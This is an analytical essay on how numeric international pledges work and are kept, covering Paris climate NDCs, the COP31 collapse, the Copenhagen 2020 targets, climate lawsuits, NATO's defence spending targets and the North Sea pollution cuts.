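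Political scientists such as Michael Gilligan and Thomas Bernauer have also criticised the assumptions behind earlier work on breadth and depth. One that deserves criticism is that all members accept the same depth. In the ten-country example, suppose the five committed countries give full weight to one another and a weight of 0.1 to the other five, who give every other country 0.1. The committed countries then cut 5.5 units each and the others 1.9, for a total of 37. That is more than the core alone (30) or the uniform shallow agreement (19), and every country is better off than under either. A broad agreement can therefore contain a deeper one if some countries have their own reasons to stay in the core. The EU is the obvious candidate for such a core, because its members share a single climate pledge and cannot easily opt out.

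### How much of the world's emissions the pledges cover

| Agreement | Countries | Share of global emissions | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, first period | 37 | About a quarter | Legally binding targets |
| Copenhagen, February 2010 | More than 90 | Over 80% | Plans submitted or requests to be associated |
| Paris, renewal round, August 2026 | 154 | 71% | New NDCs |

Participation clearly broadened after Kyoto, but the latest round of Paris pledges covers a smaller share of emissions than the Copenhagen pledges did. Much of that drop is due to the departure of the United States, the second-largest emitter. More countries have filed pledges since August, and UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from that year's climate conference, counts 163 parties with new NDCs by 9 November.

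Coverage also depends on what counts as a pledge. At the end of September 2025, parties that had formally filed pledges accounted for about 30 percent of emissions. Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* gives 63 percent for roughly the same date, because that figure includes parties that had only announced a target. Both figures are correct, but the higher one makes the round look more successful.

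Harstad measures participation by the number of countries, but their share of emissions matters more for warming. G20 members, excluding the African Union, produce 76 percent of the world's emissions, so an agreement among twenty governments could cover most emissions. Persuading another hundred small countries to pledge may have political value, and some of them will grow, but it could not make up for several large emitters staying out.

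### Breadth against depth at COP31

Governments faced a version of this trade-off at COP31, the 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye. UN climate decisions need consensus, so even the least willing party has to accept the terms. The hosts proposed an "Antalya Pact" to guide how countries carry out the Paris Agreement. The latest draft did not mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed in Dubai in 2023 to move away from them.

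According to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), the EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected to the text. Talks ran almost 50 hours past the scheduled close and ended without a pact. A Greenpeace representative said campaigners had "stopped a bad deal" but called the outcome a failure.

Accounts differ over who was at fault. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *‘Antalya pact’ at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out. They write that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its shortcomings on finance. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, describes wider divisions over fossil fuels, money and fairness. In both accounts, some governments preferred no common text to a weak one that everybody could sign.

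The parties also failed to agree on guidance about the features of NDCs, which negotiators had already put off in 2018, and postponed it to the next conference. Countries had promised at the previous conference to triple finance for adapting to climate change by 2035, but in Antalya they could not agree on the baseline, which suggests that it is much easier to get broad support for a number before its meaning is decided.

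The collapse did not cancel any country's NDC, because the governments in Antalya rejected only a text about the pledges. In Harstad's game, by contrast, rejecting a package sends everyone back to make new pledges. The EU may have had some leverage over the wording, but it could not use the vote to make another country raise its target.

### The emissions gap and projected warming

The emissions gap is the difference between the emissions countries' pledges would allow in a given year and the level consistent with a temperature goal. UNEP estimates it every year. The summary of its October 2026 report, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), compares emissions under full delivery of the new NDCs with the levels consistent with two temperature goals.

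| Change from 2025 emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New NDCs carried out in full | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | −11% | −24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | −18% | −45% |

The gap in 2035 is 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the 2°C goal and 16 billion for the 1.5°C goal, even if countries also deliver the conditional parts of their pledges. World emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes.

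UNEP changed the second benchmark in 2026. Earlier reports measured the gap against a path that would have kept warming at or very near 1.5°C and assumed that deep cuts began in 2020. Those cuts did not begin then, so UNEP now uses a path that peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and comes back down by the end of the century, with about a 50 percent chance of success. The change is sensible, because governments can no longer follow the old path. But it makes the gap look smaller, at 16 billion tonnes instead of the 25 billion measured against the old path. The apparent improvement over older figures therefore comes from the new benchmark rather than from government action.

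The UNFCCC's synthesis of pledges looks more pessimistic than UNEP's, mostly because it uses a different base year. The Straits Times reports that the UNFCCC projects emissions in 2035 will be 6 percent below 2019 levels, or 9 percent if conditions for aid are met, compared with the 60 percent needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. If emissions grew by 0.8 percent a year between 2019 and 2025, their average rate since 2016, those cuts would be about 10 and 13 percent from 2025 levels.

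UNEP also estimates how much the world will have warmed by 2100:

| UNEP report | Current policies | NDCs carried out in full | NDCs and net-zero targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C | 1.9°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 1.9°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |

Net-zero targets are promises to balance remaining emissions with removals, mostly by around mid-century. The lower warming projections depend largely on these targets, and many of the politicians who set them will have left office long before the deadlines. Business Standard reports that the UNFCCC projects warming of 1.7 to 2.3°C if countries meet both their NDCs and their long-term targets.

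About a third of the 0.3°C improvement in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) came from changes in method, and the expected removal of the American pledge would cancel another 0.1°C. That leaves roughly 0.1°C for new pledges and updated policies together. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said the new plans "barely move the needle" (Tandon and Keating, 2025, in *UNEP*).

A year later, many more countries had filed pledges, yet the projected warming if all pledges were met in full had risen. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) cites two reasons from Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the report: the United States had left the Paris Agreement, and researchers had revised past emissions upwards. The projection can therefore get worse for reasons unrelated to the pledges of the countries still in the agreement, and it can also improve without any new effort.

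### Separating pledges from cheaper technology

The draft pact in Antalya declared that the Paris Agreement was working. It credited governments with lowering expected warming from more than 4°C, "according to some projections" made before the agreement, to around 2.6°C. The 4°C figure was a high projection of warming under the policies of the time, while the 2.6°C figure assumes that every government carries out its current plan. A consistent comparison would use the 2.8°C that UNEP expects under current policies.

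Even a fair comparison would not show how much of the fall was due to pledges, but the emissions record gives a rough upper limit. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that world emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8 percent a year since 2016. If the earlier rate had continued for another decade, emissions in 2025 would have been about 9 percent higher. The Paris Agreement could account for some of that difference, but so could the pandemic, slower economic growth in some countries and cheaper clean energy. Over the decade, emissions rose in 124 countries and fell in only 63.

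Technology probably accounts for a large share of the improvement. UNEP finds that since 2015 solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected. A power company that builds a solar farm because it is cheaper than a coal plant would do so without an NDC. Its government can then promise a larger cut at no extra cost, so pledges and emissions improve together although neither caused the other.

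Governments helped make solar panels cheap by subsidising them when they were expensive, and a published national target can persuade investors that demand will last. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies affect emissions. But governments can adopt policies without making pledges, and several of the most important subsidies began before the Paris Agreement was adopted in 2015. Crediting the Agreement would require evidence that governments adopted policies because they had pledged, or because they expected others to see their results.

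UNEP projects that fully delivering the current pledges (NDCs) would lower warming by only 0.2°C compared with current policies. The pledges therefore add little to what governments are already doing, although earlier pledges may have helped bring about some of today's policies.

Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies, finds an even smaller difference in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). It projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. When a country's target allows more emissions than its policies are likely to produce, the project uses the lower policy figure, so that the target doesn't make the outlook seem worse than it is. The students in the Singapore experiment also promised levels they were already beating.

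The project's warming projection under current policies has barely changed in five years. It stood at 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024, and the rise to 2.7°C comes mostly from revised data. Over the same period, most governments announced or filed new pledges. Policies might have weakened without these pledges, particularly after the United States, Canada and New Zealand began to roll back their policies. But the projections do not yet show that the latest round of pledges has led governments to do much more than they already planned.

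## What happens when a pledge is missed

Several countries missed their Copenhagen pledges for 2020, and none of them paid a fine or faced trade sanctions for it. A government that misses its target may still face criticism abroad, unhappy voters or a lawsuit. It can avoid some of this by changing the target or leaving the agreement before the deadline.

### Who kept the 2020 pledges

*Revisiting Copenhagen climate mitigation targets* (Eskander, 2024) tracked carbon dioxide emissions in 34 countries with 2020 targets. Twelve missed their targets, including Japan, Spain and Portugal. Another seven met theirs by cutting emissions at home, but imported goods whose production raised emissions elsewhere. The other 15 met theirs without raising emissions elsewhere in this way. These counts are an imperfect measure of whether countries kept their pledges, because most pledges also covered other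 gases, and Spain and Portugal were part of a joint EU pledge that the EU as a whole met.

| Party | Pledge for 2020 | Outcome | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In the range of 17% below 2005 | Met: 21.5% below | Pandemic, decline of coal |
| EU | 20% below 1990 | Met: about 31% below | Early base year, policy, pandemic |
| China | Carbon intensity 40–45% below 2005 | Met: 48.4% below, by official figures | Policy, shift away from heavy industry |
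| Russia | 15–25% below 1990 | Low end met easily | Soviet industrial collapse |
| Japan | 25% below 1990, with conditions | Missed, after Japan replaced the target | Nuclear shutdown |
| Canada | 17% below 2005 | Missed: about 9% below | Weak policy, growth in oil and gas |

The United States met its pledge to cut emissions "in the range of 17%" below 2005 levels by 2020 because of the pandemic. Rhodium Group's *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2020* found that emissions fell by 10.3 percent that year, but would have fallen by only about 3 percent without the pandemic. Emissions would then have been about 15 percent below 2005 levels, two points short of 17 percent, though arguably still "in the range". Much of the earlier progress came from power companies burning less coal, even though the climate bill behind the pledge had failed.

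Russia is the clearest case of an easy baseline. Macintosh (2010) calculated that a 10 percent cut from 1990 would allow it 2.987 billion tonnes in 2020, so the 15 percent cut at the low end of its pledge would allow about 2.82 billion. In *Global emissions trends and G20 status and outlook*, Kuramochi, den Elzen and colleagues (2020) put Russia's 2019 emissions at 2.5 billion tonnes, after growth of about 1 percent a year since 2010, which implies about 2.3 billion tonnes in 2010. Russia could have let its emissions rise by more than a fifth from there and still met its pledge. The two sources use different data, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

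The EU's 1990 base year also made its pledge easier to meet. By 2009, the collapse of Eastern European industry, Britain's switch from coal to gas and the financial crisis had brought emissions to about 17 percent below 1990 levels. But emissions were about 24 percent below 1990 levels by 2019, so the EU did not need the pandemic to meet its pledge. Carbon pricing and support for renewables also contributed to the reduction.

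China's government wrote energy and carbon intensity targets into its five-year plans and held provincial officials to them, so policy probably explains a good part of the fall in intensity. The economy's shift towards services also contributed. China's total carbon dioxide emissions still rose by well over half between 2005 and 2020.

After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors, and in 2013 it replaced its 25 percent pledge with a cut of 3.8 percent from 2005 levels. The new target allowed an increase of about 3 percent from 1990. Other governments criticised the change but could not block it, and Japan later met the new target comfortably. Canada kept its original target and missed it by a wide margin, even though the pandemic lowered its emissions.

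A target for one year also ignores emissions in the years before it. CEEW, an Indian think tank, estimates that developed countries emitted about 25 billion tonnes more than their allowances between 2008 and 2020. It blames misuse of accounting rules and countries' failure to take part in agreements, so not all of the excess came from broken promises.

### Criticism from abroad and its cost at home

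Other governments can criticise a country that misses its pledge, a tactic known as naming and shaming. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested whether this would turn American voters against their government. In 2018, they asked 2,884 people to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut emissions by 25 percent. Each participant then read that the government had passed either no new laws or laws that cut emissions by 5 or 25 percent. Half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed.

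| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Criticism lowered the government's approval by 22 points when it had made a partial effort but by almost nothing when it had made none, probably because most people already disapproved of inaction. If foreign governments criticised only broken pledges, a government would gain about 30 points of approval, instead of 9, by moving from partial to full compliance. But the same criticism would reduce the gain from taking a first step from 47 points to 26, so a government that could manage only the smaller cut would have less reason to make it.

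Governments can also limit the damage by apologizing and promising to do more, which reduced the loss from 22 points to 8 in a follow-up experiment. Defiance did little to change opinion. Criticism of the 5 percent cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, and it made little difference whether the critics were American allies.

These are probably upper estimates of the effect on real politics. The experiment exposed every participant to the criticism, which many voters would never hear. It also measured whether participants approved of the government's climate decisions, but people vote on many other issues too.

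Dannenberg, Lumkowsky and colleagues (2023), in *Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement*, surveyed 910 experienced diplomats involved in the agreement's design. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 77 percent supported naming and shaming, and 57 percent expected it to have a substantial effect on their own country's climate policy. However, the question about support concerned using the Paris transparency system to compare countries' efforts, which a diplomat could support without wanting anyone to denounce a government.

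The diplomats expected shaming to work best in countries with good political institutions, a public worried about climate change, and ambitious, credible pledges. They expected it to work least well in countries without strong democratic institutions, such as China. Shaming may therefore keep willing countries to their pledges while having little effect on those that most need persuading. The researchers suggest it may have helped European governments stick to their climate goals after Russia cut gas supplies, when burning more coal was tempting. That is plausible, but European governments also had domestic laws and a carbon price that encouraged them to do so.

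Respondents preferred scientists and official bodies such as the UN to do the criticising, but according to UC San Diego, earlier studies found campaign groups and the media more effective. Official bodies need governments' cooperation, which makes it awkward for them to criticise governments publicly.

Criticism of a missed pledge has less effect when the pledge plays little part in domestic policy, because ministers who never planned around the number have little to change when other countries complain. Raiser (2021), in *Post-Paris*, studied how Brazil, South Africa, India and China wrote their NDCs and found that the pledges remained detached from domestic climate policy.

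### Pledges in court

Unlike other governments, a court can order a government to act. Judges seldom enforce an NDC directly. They usually rely on a national law, a constitution or a human rights treaty, and treat the government's own targets as evidence of what it could and should have done.

In December 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the government to cut national emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The environmental group Urgenda had brought the case, and the court held that a smaller cut would violate human rights. Dutch emissions in 2020 were just over 25 percent below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic and mild weather. Campaign groups also sued France. *Going for Gold*, an article on the 2024 Olympics, credits the lawsuit with putting pressure on President Emmanuel Macron. In 2021, a Paris court ordered the French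 government to make up for 15 million tonnes of emissions above its own carbon budget.

Switzerland promised to cut its emissions by 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2020, but cut them by about 19 percent. In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an association of older Swiss women, citing the missed target and gaps in Switzerland's climate law. The court awarded legal costs but no damages. Within months, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

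In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice found a duty to make a serious effort and said that a state in breach of its climate obligations may have to stop the breach, guarantee that it won't repeat it and compensate for the harm. A claimant would need to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link, which is difficult when emissions from every country mix in the same atmosphere. The court can hear a dispute only if both states consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. The opinion is therefore likely to matter more as an argument in national courts.

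Successful lawsuits over missed pledges could make later pledges weaker. Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility* warns that diplomats might "simply water down" commitments that were fully binding. In Tørstad and Wiborg's model, a government that expects courts to enforce its pledge promises less, to leave itself a larger safety margin.

### What a high compliance rate shows

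Some scholars think punishment matters less than this discussion implies. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, and usually fail because of unclear wording, a lack of capacity, or changes that take longer than expected. Since sanctions are expensive and rarely used, they recommended clearer rules, technical help and persistent questioning instead. This view became known as the managerial school, and the Paris review system closely follows its advice.

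Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that governments may comply because they choose agreements that require little of them. An agreement that requires more makes cheating more profitable, so deterring it takes a stronger punishment.

The ten-country example from the previous section shows how quickly the temptation to break a promise grows with the size of the promised cut. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. If it promises *x* units and cuts only 1, it saves (*x*² − 1)/2 in costs and loses *x* − 1 in benefits, a net gain of (*x* − 1)²/2. It therefore gains 0.4 by breaking a shallow promise to cut 1.9 units, and 40.5 by breaking a deep promise to cut 10. Criticism that lowered a government's net benefit by 1 would be enough to deter it from breaking the shallow promise, but far too little to deter it from breaking the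 deep one. A researcher who studied only the shallow agreement would find perfect compliance without sanctions, and might wrongly conclude that the deep one would not need them either.

Managerial scholars can reply that a shallow agreement may deepen as governments learn what is possible. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals began with partial cuts and moved to a full phase-out. When Russia fell behind in the 1990s, other governments helped pay for its transition. But the protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so it supports the case for enforcement as well.

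The 2020 results don't fit either theory neatly. Russia's easy success is what Downs and his co-authors would predict. Japan's failure after Fukushima fits the managerial account better, since the government lost a major source of low-carbon electricity. Canada had the money and expertise to do better, so its failure is hard to attribute to a lack of capacity.

UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed* describes a survey that David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg published in 2022. Between September 2020 and January 2021, 829 negotiators and scientists from more than 150 countries rated how ambitious national pledges were and how likely governments were to keep them. They rated Europe's pledges the most credible and those of the United States and Brazil the least. Lumkowsky told Inside Climate News, in *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, that the low American rating partly reflected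 the Trump administration's policies at the time.

Respondents who considered their own country's pledge ambitious were more likely to expect the country to keep it. The researchers take this as early evidence that the Paris design works. But when they replaced respondents' views of ambition with Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen's warming scores, more ambitious pledges looked less credible. The second result is closer to what Downs and his co-authors feared. The first may arise partly because people who trust their government rate it highly on both questions. Negotiators were more optimistic than scientists about their own countries, perhaps because they knew more about policy or because many worked for the government they were rating.

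Good government institutions were associated with greater credibility in every version of the analysis. Climate damage and dependence on fossil fuels explained little, which is surprising because both affect what a government gains or loses by keeping its pledge.

A country can also miss its target and still cut more than it would have without one. *Climate-Change Pledges, Actions and Outcomes* (de Silva and Tenreyro, 2021) found mixed compliance with climate targets, but significant emission reductions in countries that signed Kyoto or the Copenhagen Accord compared with those that did not. Numeric targets were associated with further reductions. Governments that already planned to cut emissions may have been more willing to sign, so the comparison could overstate the agreements' effect. It is still a better test of that effect than counting how many countries met their targets.

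### Leaving the agreement

Canada avoided formally missing its Kyoto target by withdrawing from the protocol. It had pledged to cut emissions to 6 percent below 1990 levels, but they were well above the 1990 level when it gave notice in December 2011. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before the final accounting. The Paris Agreement also requires a year's notice, but a company that makes a pledge on its own, as AI developers have done, can usually drop it at once.

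The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | President Trump announces the first withdrawal |
| 4 November 2020 | The first withdrawal takes effect |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States rejoins under President Biden |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders a second withdrawal |
| 7 January 2026 | Trump orders withdrawal from the UNFCCC, the underlying climate convention |
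| 27 January 2026 | The second withdrawal from Paris takes effect |

The United States' second exit from the Paris Agreement came less than a month after the end of 2025, the target year for its pledge to cut emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels. In 2024, its emissions were only about 20 percent below 2005 levels. The exit also removed its pledges for 2030 and 2035 long before anyone could tell whether it had met them.

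Withdrawal from the UNFCCC takes effect a year after the UN receives written notice, so the United States would remain a party until at least January 2027. Leaving would affect measurement because the convention separately requires developed countries to publish annual emissions inventories. The American government had already failed to submit the one due in April 2025. Outsiders could still estimate the country's emissions, but they would have no official figure to check their estimates against. A later president might also find it harder to return, since lawyers disagree about whether rejoining would need a new Senate vote.

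No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. In September 2025, with the American exit already under way, China announced its first absolute target, a cut of 7 to 10 percent from peak emissions by 2035. In November, the EU adopted a target range of 66.25 to 72.5 percent below 1990 levels. Most of the other parties also filed new NDCs, though many were late.

Retaliating by cutting emissions less would have hurt the remaining countries too, and many had their own reasons to continue, such as cheap solar power or a wish to import less fuel. But staying in the agreement is a weak sign of continued effort. Canada and New Zealand remain parties although they have begun to roll back climate policies. Developing countries made parts of their pledges conditional on support, which they are less likely to receive after the loss of American climate finance. Without that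 support, they could miss their higher, conditional targets without breaking a promise.

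## Numeric pledges on defence spending and marine pollution

NATO allies have promised to spend a set share of national output on defence, and in 1987 the countries around the North Sea promised to halve several kinds of pollution. Neither target was legally binding. In both cases, parties working under the same rules got very different results, and this helps to show which features of a pledge matter.

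### NATO's 2 percent pledge

NATO defence ministers agreed in 2006 that each ally should spend at least 2 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) on defence, but few did. In September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea, allies below 2 percent promised in NATO's *Wales Summit Declaration* (2014) to halt any decline in spending and "aim to move towards" the guideline within a decade. Sceptical Scot's *NATO's 2% target out of reach* (2015) called this the least that allies could agree on without abandoning the figure.

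Each defence ministry reports its own spending under a common definition, which NATO (2026) sets out. The definition includes military pensions and research but excludes civil defence. Coast guards and police count only in proportion to the members who are trained and equipped as soldiers and could realistically deploy abroad. NATO publishes the results in a table every year, using GDP figures from international bodies. Reporting spending is much easier than compiling an emissions inventory, because governments know what they have paid.

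Allies also agreed to review national progress annually and discuss it among defence ministers and at summits. The Paris rules bar expert reviewers from criticising an individual country, but the declaration placed no such limit on allies.

The first three rows below use NATO's August 2025 table (NATO 2025). The last two use the July 2026 update, as summarised in *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, an Estonian think tank. Iceland is left out because it has no armed forces.

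| Year | Allies at 2% or more | Share of GDP, European allies and Canada |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 of 27 | 1.40% |
| 2021 | 6 of 29 | 1.63% |
| 2024 (estimate) | 18 of 31 | 1.99% |
| 2025 | 28 of 31 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 30 of 31 | 2.53% |

When the decade ended in 2024, 13 allies were still spending less than 2 percent. But every ally that started below 2 percent was spending a larger share than in 2014, so all had moved "towards" the target and none had broken the promise as written.

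The newest figures are forecasts, which have tended to be too high. Shephard Media's *Majority of NATO countries will reach the 2% of the GDP mark* (2024) reported that 24 members would reach 2 percent that year, a count that seems to include Iceland. A year later, NATO's table showed that 18 had. In its annual report of March 2026, NATO stated that all allies had reported at least 2 percent for 2025. By July, actual spending had put Czechia at 1.86 percent, Slovenia at 1.57 and Albania at 1.48. Albania had forecast 2.01 percent, so it spent about a quarter less than forecast.

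Whether a country meets a defence target set as a share of GDP also depends on how fast its economy grows, as with the intensity targets some countries use for emissions. Lithuania's defence spending rose 1.2 percent in real terms between 2020 and 2021, but fell from 2.05 to 1.95 percent of GDP because the economy grew faster.

### Russia, American pressure and the number

*What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calculates that European allies and Canada raised their spending by 33 percent after inflation between 2014 and 2022, and by 54 percent between 2022 and 2025. Spending therefore grew about 3.6 percent a year before the full effect of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and 15.5 percent a year afterwards. Roughly 7 of the 54 percentage points come from adding Finland and Sweden, which joined NATO in 2023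 and 2024, but growth was still much faster than before. The pledge was the same in both periods, so it can't explain the acceleration by itself.

Comparing countries also suggests that the threat from Russia mattered more than the pledge. Latvia, Lithuania, Belgium and Spain all made the same pledge in 2014, when each was spending less than 1 percent of GDP on defence. By 2021, Latvia and Lithuania, which border Russia, had reached 2.16 and 1.95 percent. Belgium and Spain, which are far from Russia, had reached only 1.04 and 1.02 percent.

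Belgium and Spain were still far from the 2 percent target in 2024, two years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, at 1.29 and 1.43 percent. Both then planned to reach 2 percent in 2025, the year Donald Trump returned to office and demanded more from his allies. American pressure seems the better explanation for those late increases. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that allies would never have adopted that year's higher target without Trump, according to Agence Europe's *Allies commit to spending 5% of their GDP on defence by 2035* (2025). Rutte had reason to flatter the American president, but the timing supports his claim.

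The pressure could also be specific. ANP's *NAVO* (2026) reports that Albania was at risk of losing the right to host the next summit, and that both Albania and Czechia raised their spending under pressure before the leaders met in July. The United States can also threaten to move its troops, which makes defence very different from climate policy, where no country can withhold a stable climate from a neighbour that misses its target.

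The 2 percent target itself probably had some influence. DW, the German broadcaster, lists ten allies that filed figures between 2.00 and 2.05 percent for 2025. Some of these forecasts were optimistic, including those from Albania, Czechia and Slovenia, but ICDS found that 12 allies only just cleared 2 percent in the revised figures too. If governments had responded only to Russia and Washington, their spending should have been more spread out. Governments under pressure to spend more appear to have spent just enough to meet the target, so the pledge may have shaped how much they added even where it did not prompt the increase.

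National commitments may have helped as well. NATO's 2025 table marks ten allies as having laws or political agreements that call for spending 2 percent or more. All ten reached 2 percent in 2024, compared with 8 of the other 21. But governments that wanted to spend more were presumably also keener to make such commitments. Czechia, one of the ten, fell below 2 percent again a year later.

### The 5 percent pledge and what counts as defence

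At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, allies promised to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence and security by 2035, though Spain negotiated an exemption. The NATO (2025) declaration divides this into at least 3.5 percent for core defence and up to 1.5 percent for broader security spending. Unlike the Wales pledge, it also calls for an annual plan from each ally with a "credible, incremental path" to the core target. Allies will review the path and the balance of spending in 2029.

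The common definition applies to the 3.5 percent. The declaration has no comparable definition for the other 1.5 percent, which can include protecting critical infrastructure, defending computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, innovation and support for the defence industry. A government that already spends 1 percent of GDP on suitable ports, bridges and cyber security could therefore meet two-thirds of this guideline by relabelling that spending. In its *Defence Investment Update* (2026), NATO expected 17 allies to meet the 1.5 percent guideline in 2026 and only five to meet the core target. One would expect this difference if much of the broader spending was already in national budgets, though ICDS points out that the official figures don't track it.

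It is also unclear whether aid to Ukraine counts. In The Hague, leaders agreed to count direct contributions to Ukraine's defence, but NATO's explanation of its common definition, updated in June 2026, still describes direct military aid to a partner country as ineligible. An outsider would need to know which rule each ministry followed before comparing the ministries' totals.

Relabelling is a less convincing explanation for the increase under the old 2 percent target. CSIS finds that the average share of defence budgets spent on equipment rose from 13 percent in 2014 to nearly 32 percent in 2025, while the share spent on personnel, which includes pensions, fell from almost 60 percent to 35 percent. If governments had merely reclassified pensions or police as defence spending, the opposite would have happened. But the pledge measures only spending, so a country can meet it by buying expensive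 weapons that arrive late or don't work.

It is too early to judge the new target, but some governments still have large increases to make. Janes, a defence intelligence company, forecasts that allies other than the United States will average only 2.5 percent in 2030, which would leave most of the increase to the final five years. Britain had set no timetable other than the 2035 deadline, according to CEPA, another Washington think tank. The annual plans will help only if other allies object to those that delay the increases.

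### Halving pollution in the North Sea

In the 1970s, parts of the North Sea suffered serious eutrophication, in which nitrogen and phosphorus from sewage and farms feed a surge of algae. As the algae decay, they use up oxygen that fish and other animals need. In November 1987, ministers from eight countries agreed in London to cut these nutrients by "the order of 50%" between 1985 and 1995, according to *Eutrophication* (2010) by OSPAR, the body through which governments protect the north-east Atlantic. The ministers set the same aim for toxic, long-lasting substances that reach the sea through rivers.

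The target was loose in several ways. "Of the order of" left room for argument, and the 1985 baseline gave governments credit for two years of cuts they had already made. The nutrient target also covered only areas where the inputs were likely to cause pollution. Six months later, the British government stressed this limit in Parliament and said it would consider whether its own waters needed any action (Hansard, 1988). In 1990, ministers tightened the target for toxic substances to a cut of 50 percent or more in each listed substance (North Sea Conference, 1990), so a government could no longer offset a small cut in one with a larger cut in another.

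Governments estimated what their sewage works, factories and farms discharged, and OSPAR developed common methods for doing so. Governments could also measure concentrations in rivers and multiply them by the flow, but in a wet year rain washes more nitrogen off the land, which can hide an improvement.

Ministers reviewed the results themselves. By their 1990 conference in The Hague, every North Sea state had written an action plan for toxic substances, but the North Sea Conference's *The implementation of the ministerial declaration of the second international conference* found it too early to say whether the targets would be met. In 1993, ministers held an extra meeting, partly to discuss why the pledges on nutrients and pesticides were proving so hard to keep. Agriculture ministers also attended (North Sea Conference, 1993). The 1987 declaration had come from the ministers responsible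 for protecting the North Sea, who did not control farm policy.

By 1995, most of the countries had cut phosphorus by roughly half. Nitrogen fell much less, typically by around a quarter. France, for example, reported a cut of 26 percent. Results for toxic substances also varied. Between 1985 and 1990, the amount of cadmium that British rivers carried to the North Sea fell by 61 percent and mercury by 51 percent, but the pesticide lindane fell by only 30 percent, according to Hansard (1991).

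### Why phosphorus fell faster than nitrogen

Much of the phosphorus came from sewage and detergents. Manufacturers could replace the phosphates in washing powder, and sewage works could remove phosphorus by adding chemicals that make it settle out. Governments owned or regulated the sewage works and knew where they discharged.

Most nitrogen came from fertiliser and manure on hundreds of thousands of farms. Cutting it meant changing how farmers fed animals, spread manure and grew crops, while European subsidies still rewarded them for producing more. Nitrate also travels slowly through soil and groundwater, so using less fertiliser in 1990 might not have improved the nearest river by 1995.

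Countries also had more to gain at home from cutting phosphorus than from cutting nitrogen. Phosphorus is usually the main cause of algal growth in lakes and rivers, whereas nitrogen tends to matter more at sea, so more of the benefit from cutting nitrogen went to neighbouring countries. Cutting nitrogen also helped at home, because nitrate contaminates drinking water, but governments had a weaker reason to confront their farmers over it.

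The declaration may deserve only part of the credit for the fall in phosphorus. Several countries had begun to restrict phosphates in detergents before 1987. In 1988, a toxic algal bloom spread along the Scandinavian coast, and a virus killed thousands of seals, which many people blamed on pollution. In 1991, the European Community adopted binding laws on urban waste water and on nitrates from farms. OSPAR writes that countries pursued its nutrient targets mainly through such European and other international measures. The declarations may have made those laws easier to pass, but the laws covered both nutrients, so legal force doesn't explain why phosphorus fell so much faster than nitrogen.

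### Whether non-binding promises go further

*The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) contains the best-known comparison of binding and non-binding environmental promises. In its case studies, contributors examined how governments carried out commitments on wildlife protection, the ozone layer, whaling, European air pollution, the Baltic and North Seas, nuclear dumping, and trade in hazardous chemicals. The editors concluded that non-binding instruments often let governments make clearer and more ambitious promises, because an unexpected failure would not put them in breach of the law. Governments negotiating a treaty tended to protect themselves with vague wording or targets they were sure to meet.

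In 1988, governments adopted a binding protocol on European air pollution that required them only to freeze nitrogen oxide emissions at 1987 levels by 1994. Twelve of them also signed a non-binding declaration promising cuts of about 30 percent by 1998. Several missed that target, but it was more ambitious than the freeze.

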